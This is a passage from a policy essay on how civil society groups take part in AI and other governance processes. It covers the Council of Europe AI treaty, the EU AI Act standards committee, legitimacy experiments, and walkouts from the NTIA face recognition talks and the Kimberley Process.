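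A new committee began negotiating the treaty in 2022. That September, the United States proposed a drafting group limited to potential parties to the treaty, meaning governments and the EU. The International Chamber of Commerce, which followed the talks for business, reports that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support (ICC 2023). The United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe, although critics tended to blame non-members for closing the talks.

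Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote to the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking to join the drafting group or at least to watch it silently. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that four member states supported closer observation when the committee discussed the request that January. The committee upheld its decision to keep observers out of the drafting group, but at the same meeting it widened access to the plenary by giving observer status to four more organisations.

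Schneider replied that involving outsiders in treaty talks did not mean opening every step to them. He also offered the observers a procedure that has no equivalent for guests at AI summits. The plenary would meet before and after every drafting session, and observers could propose wording there. Within a few days of each session, they would receive the new text with reasons for the changes.

Observers still thought they had lost a lot. For *Beyond Code*, a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) interviewed people from six groups that had taken part in the treaty talks, the EU's work on the AI Act, or both. All six said their opportunities had narrowed when the new committee took over. They learned about progress afterwards and could only react, and the deadlines left them little time to agree on a response. Six interviews are not many, and groups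 with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but the official record confirms the change they described.

The rule also kept companies out of the drafting group. Meta and Microsoft attended the January plenary on the same terms as the rights groups. But exclusion does less harm to a company that can brief the governments in the drafting group, and the interviewees said large technology companies could reach delegations much more easily than they could.

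The excluded groups kept supporting the treaty. Seven organisations pressed their demands from outside the drafting group in the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reports that a larger coalition wrote to the chair on 4 July. The coalition wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally, with no blanket exemption for national security and defence (ARTICLE 19, *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*).

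The groups mostly lost on both points. Each country can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, and national security is exempt. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted the unequal treatment of public and private actors. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the treaty to have limited effect because it exempts most private sector activity.

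Letting civil society groups observe the drafting group without speaking probably wouldn't have changed this. The United States wanted the private sector left out, and other governments badly wanted the United States to join the treaty. But observers would have learned which governments were wavering, and groups in those countries could have pressed them. Outsiders got a little of this information when Statewatch published an early draft, with comments from several member states, in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

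When negotiators finished the text in March 2024, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said it struck the right balance because it had "benefitted from the input of governments and experts, and industry and civil society". Civil society observers had indeed commented throughout, but she was citing their input to recommend a text whose main exemptions they had opposed and whose drafting they had not been allowed to watch. The same groups could reasonably complain of being excluded in 2023 and used in 2024.

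An excluded group can still lend its name to the result. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, one of the six organisations that wrote to Schneider, later ran a campaign urging governments to sign and ratify the treaty. Gálvez Callirgos (2025), in *Pathways to Inclusion*, credits the group's letter of December 2024 with Canada's signature two months later. That seems generous, because Canada had helped negotiate the treaty and may have intended to sign anyway. The campaign made sense for a group that preferred a weak treaty to none, and its support didn't depend on being given a seat.

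### The committee that writes the AI Act's standards

No rule bars civil society from JTC 21, the committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that writes technical standards for the AI Act. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the law. Earlier European standards covered areas such as machine safety and chemicals in toys. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) notes that the EU is using standards for the first time to put rules on fundamental rights into practice.

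Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 members of the committee. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Civil society had 9%, or about 13 people. Euronews reports that Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two, which gives these four American companies about as many members as all of European civil society.

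The European Commission (2025) replied that the committee had more than 200 registered experts and that no official breakdown existed yet. If so, the watchdog counted at most about 70% of them, so its percentages are only estimates. The Commission also said that experts from civil society were "clearly more numerous than for other safety regulations". That may well be true, but the comparison is undemanding because a standard for lifts, unlike one for AI, doesn't have to settle what counts as unfair discrimination.

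Open membership helps only those who can use it. Most of the experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to taking part, including the time involved, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) still describes a committee drawn largely from industry, with civil society held back by a lack of resources or awareness.

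The committee's openness is also doubtful. *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, describes an unnamed participant's experience that you need to know someone inside, such as the chair of a working group, to be invited. The report lists three organisations that represent civil society on the committee. They speak for consumers, trade unions and the environment, and none specialises in digital rights.

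People who don't belong to a national standards body can still comment on a draft during its public enquiry, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). By then the committee has written the draft, and under a calendar presented in late 2025 it resolves comments within strict time limits. An outsider can get a sentence corrected but has little chance of changing the approach.

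### What keeps groups away?

The widest survey of these barriers comes from Globethics, a Geneva-based organisation that promotes ethical leadership. In June 2025 it surveyed 85 organisations in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, then held focus groups and interviews over the next two months. Gálvez Callirgos, who led the work, reports that 60% named limited money as a major barrier, 49% a lack of technical expertise and 42% too few staff. About half had taken part in an AI governance process in the previous three years. These organisations rated their own influence at 3.2 out of 5 on average, but when respondents ranked the influence of different actors worldwide, they placed civil society last.

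These figures probably understate the barriers. Globethics recruited through its own networks, and nearly half the organisations had more than 50 staff, which is large for a campaigning group. The sample also included universities. Only one respondent thought translating policy documents into local languages would do most to strengthen civil society's role, but the survey relied mainly on English, so the groups that most needed translation were the least likely to answer it.

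Renaissance Numérique held three discussions in Geneva, Brussels and Paris during 2024 with more than 60 experts, including government officials and employees of Google and Microsoft. Participants described similar shortages of money, time and expertise, and added that funders tend to pay for projects and seldom for an organisation's running costs. This makes it hard to follow a standards committee for several years, because the work has no obvious end and may produce nothing a funder can publicise. Discussions like these are useful for explaining a problem, but they can't show how common it is.

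Ki and colleagues contacted 17 groups and obtained six interviews of 30 to 45 minutes each. Interviewees mentioned visas and travel costs as barriers to attending meetings, and doubted that meeting online was an adequate substitute. People who attend in person can talk to officials in the corridor, where several interviewees thought the useful conversations happened. One said consultations could feel like a box-ticking exercise, but also that many decision-makers turned out to be open to real discussion.

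The studies point to different remedies. When asked what would most strengthen their role, 59% of the Globethics respondents chose technical training and 54% chose funding, while only 15% chose more inclusive governance mechanisms. Ki and colleagues conclude that the institutions are a large part of the problem and that people pay too much attention to civil society's lack of technical skill.

The samples may explain much of this disagreement, because a group tends to notice the barrier it has reached. Only eight of the 85 organisations in the Globethics survey had worked on international negotiations, so few of them had been kept out of a drafting group. The people whom Ki and colleagues interviewed already had the money and expertise to take part in European processes, but were then shut out of closed meetings. More training and funding would bring more groups into the plenary, but those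 groups would still be shut out of the closed meetings.

Another possible explanation, from research on companies, is that organisers invite the people who are useful to them. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what AI developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommended participation as a way to rebalance decision-making power. They then surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 58% had involved typical users of their system. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said the system affected it.

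In one study, practitioners were not significantly more or less likely to involve a group if they expected a system to affect it. They also tended to bring in outsiders late, to test a prototype whose purpose managers had already decided. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The study covered product design and drew most of its participants from a paid online panel, so it provides little direct evidence about treaties or summits. But governments also have an incentive to invite people whose advice they can use.

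### Who speaks for civil society?

An organiser can shape civil society's message by choosing who takes part, without changing what anyone says. Suppose a ministry has five seats to fill. If it chooses by technical knowledge, it will mostly get research institutes. If it chooses by number of members, it will get unions and consumer federations. If it chooses whoever can attend at short notice, it will favour groups with an office in the capital. Each rule is defensible, but each would produce a different account of what civil society wants.

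The Council of Europe welcomed new observers to its treaty talks, but according to Gálvez Callirgos, they came largely from Europe and North America. Groups from Africa, Latin America and Asia were absent, even though countries all over the world can join the treaty. She blames a reliance on existing European networks. As a result, poorer countries' unequal access to computing power received less attention in the talks.

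*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from 2026, which show how much the answer depends on whom you ask. One, from 84 academics, groups and experts, mostly in the Global Majority, centred on human rights. Two others, one with more than 200 signatories and one with 141, focused on independent evaluation of AI systems. The fourth came from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, who aren't civil society, and asked the US government to help "buy time to address emerging risks". All four wanted independent oversight, but few people signed more than one. A government that invited only one letter's signatories would hear a consistent message and might mistake it for a consensus.

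The most bitter dispute over representation is between groups worried about catastrophic risks, such as losing control of a very capable system, and groups worried about harms already happening. Each side has accused organisers of favouring the other.

Renaissance Numérique argues for concentrating on present harms. It says organisations financed by Silicon Valley billionaires have lobbied around the world for "longtermism", the view that improving the distant future should take priority. It finds 21 such organisations in a Stanford database, 17 of which have offices in the United States or United Kingdom. It argues that focusing on speculative dangers lets companies escape responsibility for harms that are already evident, such as discrimination and monopoly. People who suffer none of those harms can also more easily turn their attention to other concerns.

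Groups concerned with catastrophe make the opposite complaint. In February 2025 the campaign group PauseAI protested in several countries because it thought the Paris summit was neglecting safety. Such groups argue that courts can, at least in principle, compensate a rejected job applicant, but nobody could undo a catastrophe. They add that workers and consumers have organisations to defend them, while the victims of a disaster that hasn't happened have none. This is a good reason to appoint someone to speak for those victims, though it also means that nobody can check whether that person represents them well.

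Groups concerned with present harms can cite Bletchley and the EU's code of practice as losses, and groups concerned with catastrophe can cite the EU expert group's footnote on long-term risks and the Paris summit. So organisers as a whole don't seem to favour either camp. Each organiser picks a theme for its own reasons, and the theme determines whose expertise looks relevant.

The argument about money doesn't settle who represents the public. Renaissance Numérique also reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM are among the most common funders of the 130 non-commercial organisations in the same database, which covers work on "responsible" and "ethical" AI as well as "safe" AI. The camps also overlap. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted action on present harms at the Bletchley summit and stronger incentives for safety at the Paris summit. An organiser who wants to avoid a demand can still invite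 the camp that isn't making it, and the dispute between the camps makes this easier to get away with.

### Do small meetings and deadlines justify selection?

Organisers can reasonably say that governments can't negotiate in front of hundreds of organisations and that a summit of 150 people has to turn most applicants away. Officials also have to find the useful contributions among thousands and judge whether a group speaks for anyone but itself.

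This justifies limiting the number of seats, but the organiser doesn't have to fill them. Groups could choose a few delegates themselves, which would answer the complaint about representation. However, somebody would have to decide which groups may vote, and the largest might win every seat. An organiser who picks the members can at least make sure that one comes from Africa or from a disability group. Nearly 40 organisations in the Globethics survey said that poor coordination already weakened civil society, so groups might also struggle to agree on delegates before a deadline.

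The argument that excluding civil society saves time has less support in these two cases. In January 2023, Council of Europe officials expected the treaty talks to end that September. Negotiators agreed on a draft six months late, in March 2024, even though the drafting group had no observers. The industry-dominated standards committee has also been slow, and Gardhouse and colleagues name its delays as a key factor in the EU's decision to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Both bodies might have taken even longer with more civil society members, but governments and companies could clearly cause long delays by themselves.

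Schneider defended the closed drafting group by appealing to the long-established practice of cooperation between governments, not to size or speed. The practical argument for that custom is that diplomats make concessions more readily when nobody is reporting on them. It applies even to silent observers, who would take up no time but would end the privacy.

The committee could have admitted observers on condition that they kept the discussions confidential. That would have restricted their campaigning, and the Council of Europe could still have truthfully said that civil society was present.

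## Does the presence of critics make the public accept an outcome?

An organiser who can truthfully say that civil society was present benefits only if this makes somebody more willing to accept the outcome. People who complain of co-optation usually assume that it has this effect on the public. If it doesn't, joining can still take up a group's staff time and limit its freedom to speak, but the group can't make a bad text more respectable just by attending.

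Experiments on climate talks and international organisations partly support the assumption that the presence of critics makes the public accept an outcome. People respond to explicit praise from civil society, and to news that a government has let groups in or thrown them out. Results conflict on whether attendance alone has an effect.

### Letting groups in and throwing them out

Bernauer and Gampfer ran three survey experiments on UN climate negotiations (*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, 2013). They recruited participants from several countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks (Gampfer, *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, 2013).

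The first experiment asked participants to fill five places in their country's delegation to the next climate conference. Most chose two or three people from government and the rest from civil society. It made no difference whether the researchers had first told them that talks should be transparent and representative, that talks should produce an effective outcome, or nothing. So participants liked including civil society, but not obviously for the reasons political theorists give.

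The second experiment comes closest to testing the usual complaint about co-optation. One group of participants saw a delegation of officials only, and another saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Both groups then rated how transparent and representative the talks would be, and whether the delegation had the skills to get a good agreement. The ratings hardly differed. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives, which may have offset part of any gain from including the other two.

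In the third experiment, participants rated one of these delegations and then learned that its membership would change from the following year. Their ratings "fell dramatically" on all three measures if they heard that only officials would remain, according to Gampfer, who gives no figures in his summary. Ratings rose substantially when participants heard that civil society would join.

The groups' departure therefore does lower support, at least when the government removes them. The experiment didn't test groups that leave by choice and give their reasons. The public might take such an exit as a warning about the text, or might blame the group for giving up. The design probably exaggerates the effect, because asking people for a second rating right after telling them about a change encourages them to react to it.

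Still, the result suggests that an organiser has more to lose by expelling a group than by never inviting it. This gives members of a standing body some protection, but guests at a summit that changes hosts each time have less, since few people will compare one guest list with the next.

Two later studies found that inclusion did raise ratings. Bernauer, Gampfer and colleagues (2017), in *Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-Making?*, surveyed 932 people in China. Some civil society involvement, compared with none, raised ratings of transparency by 14% and of representation by 24%. But as the researchers point out, few civil society organisations in China are independent of the government. If participants had real Chinese organisations in mind, they were giving credit for the presence of groups that could hardly have objected, but they may have imagined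 independent ones.

*Civil Society and Global Environmental Governance* (Read, 2022), a master's thesis at Leiden University, repeated part of the second 2013 experiment, this time in Germany. Inclusion raised support and had an especially strong effect on how much expertise people expected the delegation to have, which conflicts with the tiny differences in the original. Neither study settles the matter, because Read relied partly on a convenience sample and the original used Mechanical Turk workers, who don't represent the general public either.

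If expertise is the main reason for the effect, people may think that scientists and campaigners made a text better informed without thinking that they approved of it. A group could then strengthen a text's reputation even if everybody knew the group disagreed with parts of it.

### Praise and criticism from civil society

Explicit praise has a clearer effect. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) surveyed almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some read that "most civil society organizations praise" a body such as the UN for being highly democratic or for doing a very good job. Others read criticism, or similar messages from their own government or the body itself. A control group read no message. Everyone then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10.

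Praise from civil society raised confidence by 0.356 points on average, while the organisation's praise of itself had no statistically significant effect. This gives an institution a good reason to seek outside praise, and Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that its best chance of gaining legitimacy is to mobilise supporters in civil society and national politics. But praise from governments worked about as well as praise from civil society, so an organiser with enough government support may not need civil society groups.

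Civil society's praise raised confidence in the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, but not detectably in the EU or in NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. People had argued about the EU and NAFTA for years and had probably made up their minds. In Germany, positive messages had no detectable effect. The messages also described praise from "most" civil society organisations, which one group with a seat can't deliver.

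Across all speakers, criticism had a slightly larger effect than praise, lowering confidence by 0.277 points while praise raised it by 0.240. For civil society, praise had the larger effect, and in the United Kingdom its criticism had no detectable effect. That is discouraging for a group that plans to join a process and rely on public objections to keep its participation from counting as approval.

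A later experiment tested the effect of an organisation's rules instead of what others said about it. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2022), in *Effects of Institutional Legitimation in International Organizations on Popular Legitimacy*, showed pairs of imaginary organisations with different features to just over 2,000 people in each of two countries, Germany and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 9, confidence was 0.554 points higher in the United States and 0.634 points higher in Germany when citizens had a say than when only powerful countries did. Publishing information about decisions, instead of keeping it confidential, raised confidence by about 0.457 points in both countries.

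Those participation figures are for citizens; the experiment treated non-governmental organisations as a separate option. The figures suggest that people value influence over decisions, but participants had to accept the description of each organisation as true. If an organiser describes a token seat as "a say" and nobody contradicts it, the public may credit that seat with influence the group never had.

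### What an endorsement tells an observer

Someone who has no time to read a text can learn about it from a critic's endorsement only if the critic might have refused to endorse it.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a text is good. A critic endorses good texts with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.3. Out of 100 good texts and 100 bad ones, the critic would endorse 90 good and 30 bad. So 90 of the 120 endorsed texts are good, and an endorsement should raise the observer's estimate to 0.75. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

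(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the critic attends the meetings regardless of a text's content, it will be present for all 200 texts, half of them good, so its attendance should leave the estimate at 0.5. An observer who mistakes attendance for endorsement will still move to 0.75. The organiser gains as much as it would from a real endorsement, without improving the text or persuading the critic. It can also get this gain with every text, whereas the critic would really endorse only three bad texts in ten.

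Dissent can correct the mistake. If a critic reviews 100 bad texts and 100 good ones, and publishes a dissent on 70 of the bad and 10 of the good, then 70 of the 80 texts it objects to are bad. A dissent should lower an observer's estimate that a text is good to 0.125. The communique that civil society participants published at Bletchley recorded their dissent, but it can only affect observers who hear about it.

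A critic's silence is harder to interpret. If observers know that the critic is free to dissent and does so at these rates, they can learn as much from its silence as from an endorsement.

| What the observer learns | Good texts (of 100) | Bad texts (of 100) | Chance that the text is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic endorsed it | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |
| The critic attended, as it always does | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
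| The critic published a dissent | 10 | 70 | 0.125 |
| The critic was free to dissent and stayed silent | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |
| A confidentiality rule kept the critic silent | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

The cases in the last two rows look identical to anyone who doesn't know the terms of the group's seat. An organiser therefore benefits most from a group known for speaking out that has quietly agreed not to. Publishing the confidentiality terms would remove much of this benefit, because observers would then know that they couldn't infer anything from the group's silence.

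An organiser can also make a real endorsement less informative by choosing whom to quote. Suppose it invites five critics like this one, who judge independently, and announces only that a critic endorsed the text. At least one of the five would endorse a bad text about 83% of the time, so the announcement should raise the estimate only to about 0.55. Real groups talk to each other and tend to agree more than independent critics would, which would make the announcement somewhat more informative.

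### Harsh critics and sympathetic advisers

Most groups that join a governance process already lean one way, and observers usually know it. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert published a model of how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice, which Myers (1998) applies to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. Calvert argues that, contrary to the conventional view, a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, because a recommendation that goes against the adviser's bias gives the decision maker a warning that a neutral adviser's recommendation would not.

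In an invented example, a harsh critic endorses few texts, good or bad, while a sympathetic adviser endorses nearly all the good ones and half the bad ones. The observer again starts at 0.5.

| Adviser | Endorses good texts | Endorses bad texts | Chance after an endorsement | Chance after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh critic | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Sympathetic adviser | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

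A harsh critic's endorsement is the most valuable one an organiser can get, while its objection does relatively little damage because people expected it. This might explain why praise from civil society moved people more than its criticism did in the 2020 experiment. But praise and criticism from governments showed the same pattern, and people don't generally expect governments to criticise the organisations they belong to, so surprise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

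Calvert also found that under certain reasonable circumstances a rational decision maker should practise selective exposure, which means seeking out sources that lean towards a view they already hold. The same numbers show why. Suppose an official thinks a draft has a 0.8 chance of being good and will drop it only if that falls below 0.5. Only the sympathetic adviser can change the decision, because their objection lowers the estimate to 0.29, while the harsh critic's lowers it only to 0.68.

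An official who mostly consults friendly groups may want useful advice, not just approval. But outsiders who don't share the official's confidence learn more when a harsh critic approves. An official who wants public approval therefore has more reason to invite critics than one who wants to be warned about problems. If an organiser makes an effort to include its best-known critics and then gives little attention to what they say, that suggests it wanted approval more than advice, though it may simply be overworked.

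These calculations treat an adviser's habits as fixed, but real advisers can slant what they say to influence the decision. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. If the leader initially consults both and the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser.

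Expertise only partly protects a civil society group's seat. An official who feels no hostility towards a well-informed group may still stop consulting it because their aims differ so much that its advice is no longer credible. The group may then have a reason to moderate its demands even if its views haven't changed.

### Which audience matters?

All these experiments concerned climate policy or international organisations in general, so their results may not carry over to AI. Environmental groups have taken part in climate talks for decades, and people may trust familiar kinds of organisation more than an AI research institute they have never heard of.

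Results vary even between the policy areas that researchers have tested. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. They told participants, for example, that the UN held its meetings on a subject in public, or that it solved problems effectively. When they combined the results for security, economic and climate policy, each of the six features they tested raised confidence by between 0.256 and 0.528 points on an 11-point scale. On climate policy alone, none had a statistically significant effect. The study tested public meetings, not civil society seats, so it doesn't directly contradict the climate experiments. But the variation between policy areas is a reason to be careful about applying any of these numbers to an AI summit.

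A more serious problem is that few citizens know which groups take part in these processes. *Communication by Global Elites* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) cites surveys from 51 countries in which about 42% of people could identify the permanent members of the UN Security Council and about 30% knew where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. Presumably far fewer could name the rights groups that helped draft the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

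Experimenters avoid this problem by telling participants who took part or who praised whom, so they measure the effect on people who have just received the information. Even then, many participants don't take it in. In the 2022 experiment, only 66% of the Americans and 54% of the Germans passed a simple attention check, and Dellmuth and Tallberg based their main results on those who did. However, the experiments usually tested a single short message, and people who hear the same claim repeatedly may respond more strongly.

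The audience that matters may be much smaller than the public. Legislators, their staff, journalists and officials from other governments read lists of participants. They often have no time to read a long technical text, so they have a reason to judge the text by the list. A handful of them can decide whether a code wins approval or a newspaper reports a controversy.

These readers know more about the groups and can call them to ask what they thought, which should make them harder to mislead. The eight current and former members of the European Parliament who protested against the third draft of the EU's code evidently didn't take civil society's participation for consent, but they had followed the AI Act closely. A legislator in another country who is considering copying the code may know only that civil society took part.

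Researchers could test this by showing legislative staff the same AI policy text in four versions: with no list of participants, with a list, with a list and an endorsement, and with a list and a published dissent. If the list alone raised support almost as much as the list with an endorsement, that would be good evidence that professional readers mistake participation for approval. The fourth version would show how much a published dissent reduces the support gained from the list.

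## What happens when groups refuse a seat or walk out?

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of leaving. It describes two responses to an organisation in decline, *exit*, which means leaving it, and *voice*, which means complaining in the hope of improving it. People who could leave get more attention when they complain. But if leaving is easy, many leave without complaining, and those who care most about quality often go first, so an organisation can lose its best critics when it most needs them.

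Hirschman also thought that some people stay too long, such as the officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside President Lyndon Johnson's administration. Hardly any of them resigned in protest, and their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, whose objections were predictable and easy to discount.

A threat to leave gives a group influence only if its departure would hurt the organiser. Suppose a walkout would do ten units of damage, and a concession would cut the chance of a walkout from 60% to 10%. The concession would spare the organiser five units of damage on average, so the organiser benefits from making it if the concession itself does it less harm than that.

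To win a concession, a walkout also has to damage whoever can grant it. In official processes, the damage often falls on someone else, because a ministry convenes the talks and wants respectable participants, while companies or other governments decide what they will accept. When Axon's advisers resigned, the embarrassment fell on the company that controlled the product, and it paused its Taser drone the same day. Groups that have left or rejected government-run processes have seldom had such a direct effect.

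### Privacy groups leave the US face recognition talks

In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, announced talks on the commercial use of face recognition. It wanted businesses and privacy groups to write a voluntary code of conduct together. They first met in February 2014.

On 16 June 2015, all nine privacy advocates who had taken part from the start withdrew. In a joint statement published by EFF (2015), they said that industry participants could not agree on any concrete situation in which companies should need a person's permission. The advocates couldn't even get agreement that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies identifying them by name. Grant (2015), writing for the Consumer Federation of America in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, said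 more bluntly that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business.

Alvaro Bedoya, a Georgetown privacy scholar and one of the nine, argued that nobody could call the process "multistakeholder" without consumer groups, according to CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. But Government Executive's *Groups Boycott Administration's Facial Recognition Talk* (2015) reports that the agency was "disappointed" but would keep meeting with whichever groups wanted to come.

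The remaining participants finished a text a year later. The agency's own record, NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, attributes the consensus on it to "a group of stakeholders" and lists the critics' statements alongside. According to the record, a biometrics trade association had submitted "Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Biometric Use" in 2014, and the American Civil Liberties Union had submitted a rival ethical framework. At the first meeting after the walkout, participants discussed a draft with almost the same title as the trade association's paper, and the final text kept most of that title. Similar titles don't show how much of the wording survived, but the talks had evidently moved towards the industry's approach.

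The final NTIA recommendations did not require consent. Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) complains that they merely "encouraged" companies to "consider" matters such as whether people had enrolled voluntarily. The federation thought the recommendations were useful only as an argument for legislation.

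The groups probably wouldn't have won a consent rule by staying, since they had made no progress towards one in 16 months. Walking out may have made the text easier to finish, because nobody left in the room would withhold agreement over the lack of a consent rule. It also kept the groups' names off the result. The agency could still announce a consensus, but only among "a group" of those who had taken part.

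The rule the groups wanted already existed in Illinois, where a 2008 law lets people sue companies that collect their face data without written permission. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million to settle a case under that law and switched off its face recognition system the following year. The walkout did not cause the settlement or the shutdown, but both support Grant's view that companies needed a stronger incentive than a voluntary code.

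### Conflict diamonds, fifteen years after Global Witness left

The Kimberley Process, launched in 2003, is an international scheme in which governments certify that rough diamonds have not funded rebel wars. Governments decide by consensus, while industry and civil society groups attend as observers. Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, exposed the trade in conflict diamonds in 1998 and helped establish the scheme.

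Global Witness left the Kimberley Process, the diamond certification scheme, on 5 December 2011. The scheme's members had recently authorised exports from two companies in Zimbabwe's Marange diamond fields, which the army had seized in 2008, killing around 200 miners. Global Witness said the scheme had also failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and with years of blatant rule-breaking by Venezuela. It wanted laws requiring independent audits of diamond companies' supply chains.

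The president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, replied that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged", according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme*. But Global Witness promised to keep working with the coalition of civil society groups that stayed.

That coalition later tried a temporary exit by boycotting the scheme in 2016, when the United Arab Emirates held the chair. It told the chair that he had to engage "constructively and genuinely" with civil society (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, 2016). Hirschman regarded a boycott as a mixture of exit and voice, because those who leave say what would bring them back. The National reports that the chair urged the coalition to stop its "self-serving" protests. By November he had also proposed a permanent secretariat and funding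 for civil society.

The scheme now has a secretariat, which is the closest either form of exit came to producing a result. But a scheme covering dozens of countries had obvious uses for a secretariat anyway. The boycott also targeted one chair for one year, so he had a reason to make an offer and could do so without rewriting the whole scheme.

A second founding organisation, the Canadian group IMPACT, left the Kimberley Process in December 2017 after a year of failed reform talks. Its director told members that "consumers are being sold something that is not real" (IMPACT, *Founding civil society member announces it is leaving Kimberley Process*, 2017). *'Blood diamond' agreement fails consumers, says NGO* (Sanderson, 2018) reported that only one international non-governmental organisation remained.

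The main reform campaigners wanted was a wider definition of conflict diamonds. The current definition still covers only diamonds that finance rebel movements and leaves out violence by governments and their armies. The latest attempt to widen it failed in New Delhi on 4 December 2026, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) reports that members adopted four administrative decisions, on subjects such as the secretariat's budget.

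The groups that stayed have therefore failed on this point too. After the 2025 meeting, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) described more than eight years of pushing for wording on "systematic or widespread violence". A few days later, the EU used that phrase in a statement regretting the failure of the talks, so the coalition may have influenced one participant's position. But it couldn't overcome the vetoes, which by its own account came from all sides.

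Under a consensus rule, a government that profits from the existing definition can block a new one, and it has little reason to care whether a London campaign group attends. The group's absence mostly embarrasses the industry and governments that already favour reform. The industry has moved somewhat, and its president asked the New Delhi meeting to decide immediately on a definition that works "for today and tomorrow". But falling demand for natural diamonds gives sellers their own reason to want a more reassuring certificate.

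The two departures didn't end the scheme's claim to include civil society either. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025) still calls it a "unique tripartite initiative including governments, industry and civil society", which is true as long as some groups stay. Governments have been more willing to work around the scheme than to reform it. The G7 countries banned imports of Russian diamonds starting in January 2024. The EU's 2017 law on supply chain checks is similar to what Global Witness had wanted, but it covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, not diamonds.

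### Rejecting the EU's disinformation code without leaving

In 2018 the European Commission set up a forum to produce a voluntary code on online disinformation. It put platforms and advertisers in a working group that wrote the text. Media organisations, civil society groups, fact-checkers and academics sat on a separate Sounding Board, whose formal task was to give an opinion on the text.

According to European Commission minutes, officials at a late meeting suggested improvements to the code "with a view towards encouraging a positive Opinion". They proposed disclosing how political advertisers choose their targets, addressing the board's concerns about algorithms, and measuring both whether companies had carried out the code and whether it worked.

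The platforms changed little between the July draft and the final version, according to Agence Europe's *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation adopted by multiparty forum despite divisions*. On 24 September the board rejected the code in *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018), saying it contained no clear and meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement. Two days later the European Commission welcomed the code anyway, but also published the board's opinion, as its *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2018) records.

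So the threat of rejection influenced the Commission, which wanted the board's approval, but hardly influenced the companies that controlled the text. The board had also asked officials to monitor the code closely and use the coming European elections as a test case. From January to May 2019, the Commission monitored Facebook, Google and Twitter, paying particular attention to those elections. This closely matched the board's request, although an outside review was already planned and officials had good reason to watch the platforms before an election. In its 2020 assessment, the Commission criticised the lack of proper indicators for measuring the code's effects, much as the board had two years earlier.

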